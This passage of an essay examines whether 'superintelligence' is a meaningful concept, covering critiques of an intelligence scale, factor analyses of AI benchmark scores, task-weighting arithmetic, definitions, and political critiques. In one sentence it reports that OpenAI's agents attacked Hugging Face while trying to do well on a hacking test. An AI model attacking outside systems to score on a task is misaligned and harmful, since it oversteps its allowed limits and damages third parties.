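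Some aspects of performance, such as speed and price, have a true zero, so they can be compared as ratios. A system can translate a thousand times as many pages in an hour as a person can, or do it for a thousandth of the price. Wang's figure makes sense for work that can be counted this way, but it is much harder to say what a thousand times better would mean for a eulogy or a custody decision. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" is vaguer but safer, because it does not imply a ratio.

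### Whether intelligence has a scale at all

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more general objection in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He thinks people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a mouse near the bottom, a genius near the top and a superintelligence beyond that. Kelly asks his readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has a measurement that could rank them. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could, but it is very bad at most other things. He concludes that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

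Kelly also argues that engineering designs involve trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. He points out that various machines have long beaten people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task that person does.

The trade-off is real, but a superintelligence has to outperform people, not specialised machines. A family car is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it is faster than any person and can carry more. Kelly's observation about physical machines is better evidence for his view, since two centuries of industry have not produced one machine with a person's whole range of physical skills. That may partly be because factories had little use for such a machine, whereas several companies are now spending heavily to build a mind with a comparable range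 of mental skills.

In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane reaches the same conclusion as Kelly by a different argument. Crane argues that people use "intelligent" to judge how well somebody thinks or acts, much as they use "moral" to judge conduct. They apply it both to solving equations and to handling a tense family dinner. In his view, no hidden property underlies all these judgements for scientists to discover and engineers to copy. He infers that no scale of intelligence could have Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

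This objection is strong against anyone who hopes to isolate the essence of intelligence and then add more of it, but weaker against Bostrom. "Good cook" is also a term of judgement with no hidden essence behind it, but a chef can still make every dish on a menu better than her neighbour does. Bostrom's definition uses that sort of comparison in each field, so somebody who wins in every field comes out ahead without any overall scale, as did the agent that won at both the maze and the card game. Crane could answer that people disagree about what counts as doing well in some fields. That would make the comparison unclear in those fields, as it does for political leadership, but not in the others.

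Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the most careful version of the objection. They imagine listing every type of task, giving each a weight and combining the results into a single score. A system might score 3.56 with one set of weights, but would get a very different score with another set that is just as reasonable. They accept that intelligence can be more or less general, since systems can differ in how many goals they can reach and in how many environments. But they deny that anyone can turn this into one number without arbitrary choices.

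Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far above people at some things and far below them at others, and to make mistakes no person would make. An image-recognition program may label thousands of photographs correctly and then take a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't accept such a mistake as proof that the program understands nothing, though critics often do, because people fall for optical illusions that would look just as foolish to a creature immune to them. They likewise argue that a machine's high score on an IQ test is no evidence that it has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

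Chilson and Schwitzgebel recommend giving up the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, but their argument doesn't quite require that. They think a system that beats people at virtually everything is much less likely than one with great strengths and some lasting weaknesses. This forecast makes sense only if "superintelligence" is a meaningful term.

### Mike Tyson and the grandmother

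Scott Alexander had answered this kind of objection in a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He says nobody needs a theory of the essence of strength to agree that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother. The claim is shorthand for many smaller ones, for example that Tyson would win at boxing, lift more and grip harder. The question of whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, because one might punch harder and the other lift more. In the same way, Alexander says, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but it is pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

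Alexander's reply shows that "smarter than humans" can be meaningful without a scale, provided that the gap is wide and favors the same side in nearly every comparison. It doesn't show that AI will ever surpass people as clearly as Tyson surpasses the grandmother in strength. Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect a comparison more like Tyson and Schwarzenegger, with people better at some tasks and machines better at others.

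He also says his view could be proved wrong, because "intelligence" is a useful word only to the extent that different mental abilities go together. "Strength" would likewise be a useless word if people with strong arms were no more likely than others to have a strong grip. Researchers can measure such relationships with correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Among people who take the SAT, the American university entrance test, verbal and mathematical scores have a correlation of 0.72, while the strength of people's left and right grips has a correlation of 0.76. By this comparison, intelligence in people is about as respectable an idea as strength. Still, one SAT score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other, since 0.72 squared is about 0.52.

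### What AI test scores have in common

Alexander mentions that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. Other researchers have looked at far more models and tests. They usually measure how much of the variation in scores could be explained by a single factor, which is one number per model that helps predict all its results. In tests of human intelligence, a single factor typically explains between 40 and 50 per cent of the variation.

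The share of variation explained by one factor can be much higher for language models. David Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor explained about 85 per cent of the variation. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that one factor explained nearly 80 per cent and three explained about 97 per cent. The additional factors separated skill at mathematics and programming from general knowledge. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They also preferred three factors and concluded that the models' abilities were not all of one kind.

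These figures are evidence against the idea that AI abilities are unrelated. A model that is unusually good at law questions is very likely to be good at chemistry questions too. But part of the correlation arises because leaderboards mix small old models with large new ones. Similarly, among children aged three to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older, but among ten-year-olds, foot size barely predicts vocabulary. The scores show that progress has raised many abilities together, which matters for forecasting, but they don't show that a single ability underlies them.

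In 2025 Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI reported that the most important pattern in AI models' test scores, after general capability, separated models that were good at long practical tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. He named this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were so typical of the first kind. He also suggested that scores might rise together because developers work on all the popular tests at once, in which case the correlations might not extend to abilities that nobody has been trying to improve.

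The studies also compare AI models with one another, whereas superintelligence requires a comparison with people. A model's high score in law may predict its score in chemistry without predicting whether it can judge from a photograph how full a cup is. Nearly all the tests are done on a screen, so even a perfect correlation among them would not show how well a model could do nursing or plumbing.

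### Where machines still do worse than ordinary people

In February 2026 Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI was weak at reliably interpreting everyday scenes and at manual work. ClockBench, a small test from September 2025, illustrates the first weakness. The eleven AI models tested could already solve difficult mathematics problems, but the best of them correctly answered 13 per cent of questions about pictures of analogue clocks, compared with about 89 per cent for people.

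Later models have narrowed that gap, and other gaps have closed faster. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, for example, AI went from near-total failure to high scores between March and December 2026. Any list of things people can do and AI cannot is therefore likely to be out of date within a year, which is a problem for critics who rest their case on a particular failure. But new tests also keep exposing weaknesses that nobody had thought to look for, making it hard for a company to announce success.

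Physical work is AI's most lasting weakness so far. Robots that won competitions in household chores at the end of 2025 still left most of the work undone. A critic arguing in late 2026 that AI was not superhuman at "virtually all" the things that matter to people would find stronger evidence in the physical work of a care home than in puzzles. That evidence counts only if the definition of superintelligence includes physical tasks, and most official definitions don't.

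### Ninety-five tasks out of a hundred

Suppose a future system takes a hundred tests that cover most of what people do. On each test, the best person alive scores 100 and the average person scores 50. The system scores 120 on 95 of the tests and 20 on the other five.

If every task counts equally, the system averages 115. A team made up of the best person at each task would average 100, so the system wins. But suppose someone thinks the five tasks matter more than the rest, and gives them a share w of the total weight. The system's score becomes

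120(1 − w) + 20w = 120 − 100w

It falls below the team's 100 once w is more than a fifth, but below the average person's 50 only if w is more than seven tenths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the choice of weights can decide the comparison with the team. Alexander is right that it can hardly affect the comparison with the average person, since few people would give five tasks out of a hundred most of the weight.

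The count of 95 depends on how the testers divided up the tasks. If they had split each of the five tasks the system did badly into ten smaller ones, say by replacing "cooking" with chopping, frying and so on, the same system would win at 95 tasks out of 145, or about 66 per cent. A pass mark therefore means little until somebody has settled the list of tasks.

Jobs also combine tasks. If a system is superhuman at 95 of a hundred tasks and does the other five badly, a job that needs ten of the hundred, chosen at random, has a 42 per cent chance of including at least one that the system could need help with. Real jobs don't combine tasks at random, and the system could hand the difficult part to a person or another machine. But an employer might still consider the system well short of a superintelligence, even if a tester found it superhuman at "virtually all" tasks.

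Which definitions the system meets depends on what the five tasks are.

| Definition | If the five tasks are physical | If the five tasks are social |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Probably, if its lead is large | No, because he lists social skills |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | Yes, because they are not on the list | Unclear, because there is no pass mark |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Better than experts in most domains, but its total output is unknown | The same |
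| Microsoft, 2025 | Yes, for a field that does not need them | Doubtful in medicine, where doctors must talk to patients |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Yes, if its lead is significant | Unclear, because "essentially all" has no figure |
| Wang's "every field", 2026 | No | No |
| US executive order, 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Meta's and Safe Superintelligence's wordings are missing because they give no way to decide whether a system qualifies. The gaps in the other wordings are not deep philosophical problems, because an organisation could fill them by publishing in advance a list of fields, the margin required in each, the share of fields a system must pass and the help its human opponents may have. People would argue over the list, but they would know what the organisation was trying to do. The organisation would have to include physical and social work or state that it had left them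 out.

### Who benefits from the word

Some critics care more about what talk of superintelligence achieves than about whether the idea makes sense. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan calls such talk a strategy for power. Executives make themselves seem indispensable when they warn of a machine that could end humanity and say only they are careful enough to build it. Ordinary questions, such as whether a warehouse may let software time its workers' breaks, then look trivial. He notes that forecasts of human-level AI in five to twenty years are near enough to attract investment while still postponing accountability.

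O'Sullivan objects to how the concept of superintelligence is used in politics and business. He says he does not deny its merits as Bostrom set it out, and his objection would stand even if the concept were perfectly clear. Similarly, a drug company can profit from making people worry about a disease that is real and can be precisely diagnosed. He comes closer to the older dispute when he praises projects run by indigenous groups and trade unions for treating intelligence as bound to bodies, relationships and particular places. But he presents this as a better thing to build, not as proof that superintelligence is impossible.

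Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, published the day before Trump signed his order, argues that vague words such as "intelligence" encourage lawmakers to think about rogue minds when they should be thinking about unreliable software. John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a proposal to fund a summer workshop, largely to set the project apart from cybernetics, the leading approach of the time. Marvin Minsky, who helped write the proposal, later called "intelligence" a suitcase word because people pack so many different things into it.

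The executive order is a good example of what worries Sinha. It applies a name that once described a distant goal to products already on sale, and a voter who hears that a government office uses Super Intelligence could easily overestimate what the office has bought. That is a reason to object to the order's use of the word, but researchers can still use the word precisely.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it can be done, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He blames the pursuit of superintelligence for reckless experiments, including one in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to do well on a hacking test. He wants AI companies to concentrate on useful products.

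Newport argues that superintelligence is out of reach and that pursuing it is harmful. Both claims assume that he and his readers know roughly what a superintelligence would be, since a meaningless goal cannot be many inventions away. Machines settled several famous mathematical problems within weeks of his essay, which makes his confidence that superintelligence is far off harder to share, though mathematics is only one field. His argument about harm does not depend on how far off it is, because people who believe they are close to the most important invention in history may take risks for it whether or not they are right.

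Self-interest matters most when the people who gain from success also decide what counts as success. OpenAI and Microsoft have already faced this problem with AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it. In 2023 they reportedly agreed on a test based on profits of about $100 billion. That test is precise, but a company could pass it by selling enough ordinary chatbots. In October 2025 they agreed instead that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. A similar panel could judge claims of superintelligence, but it would first need a list of tasks and a pass mark.
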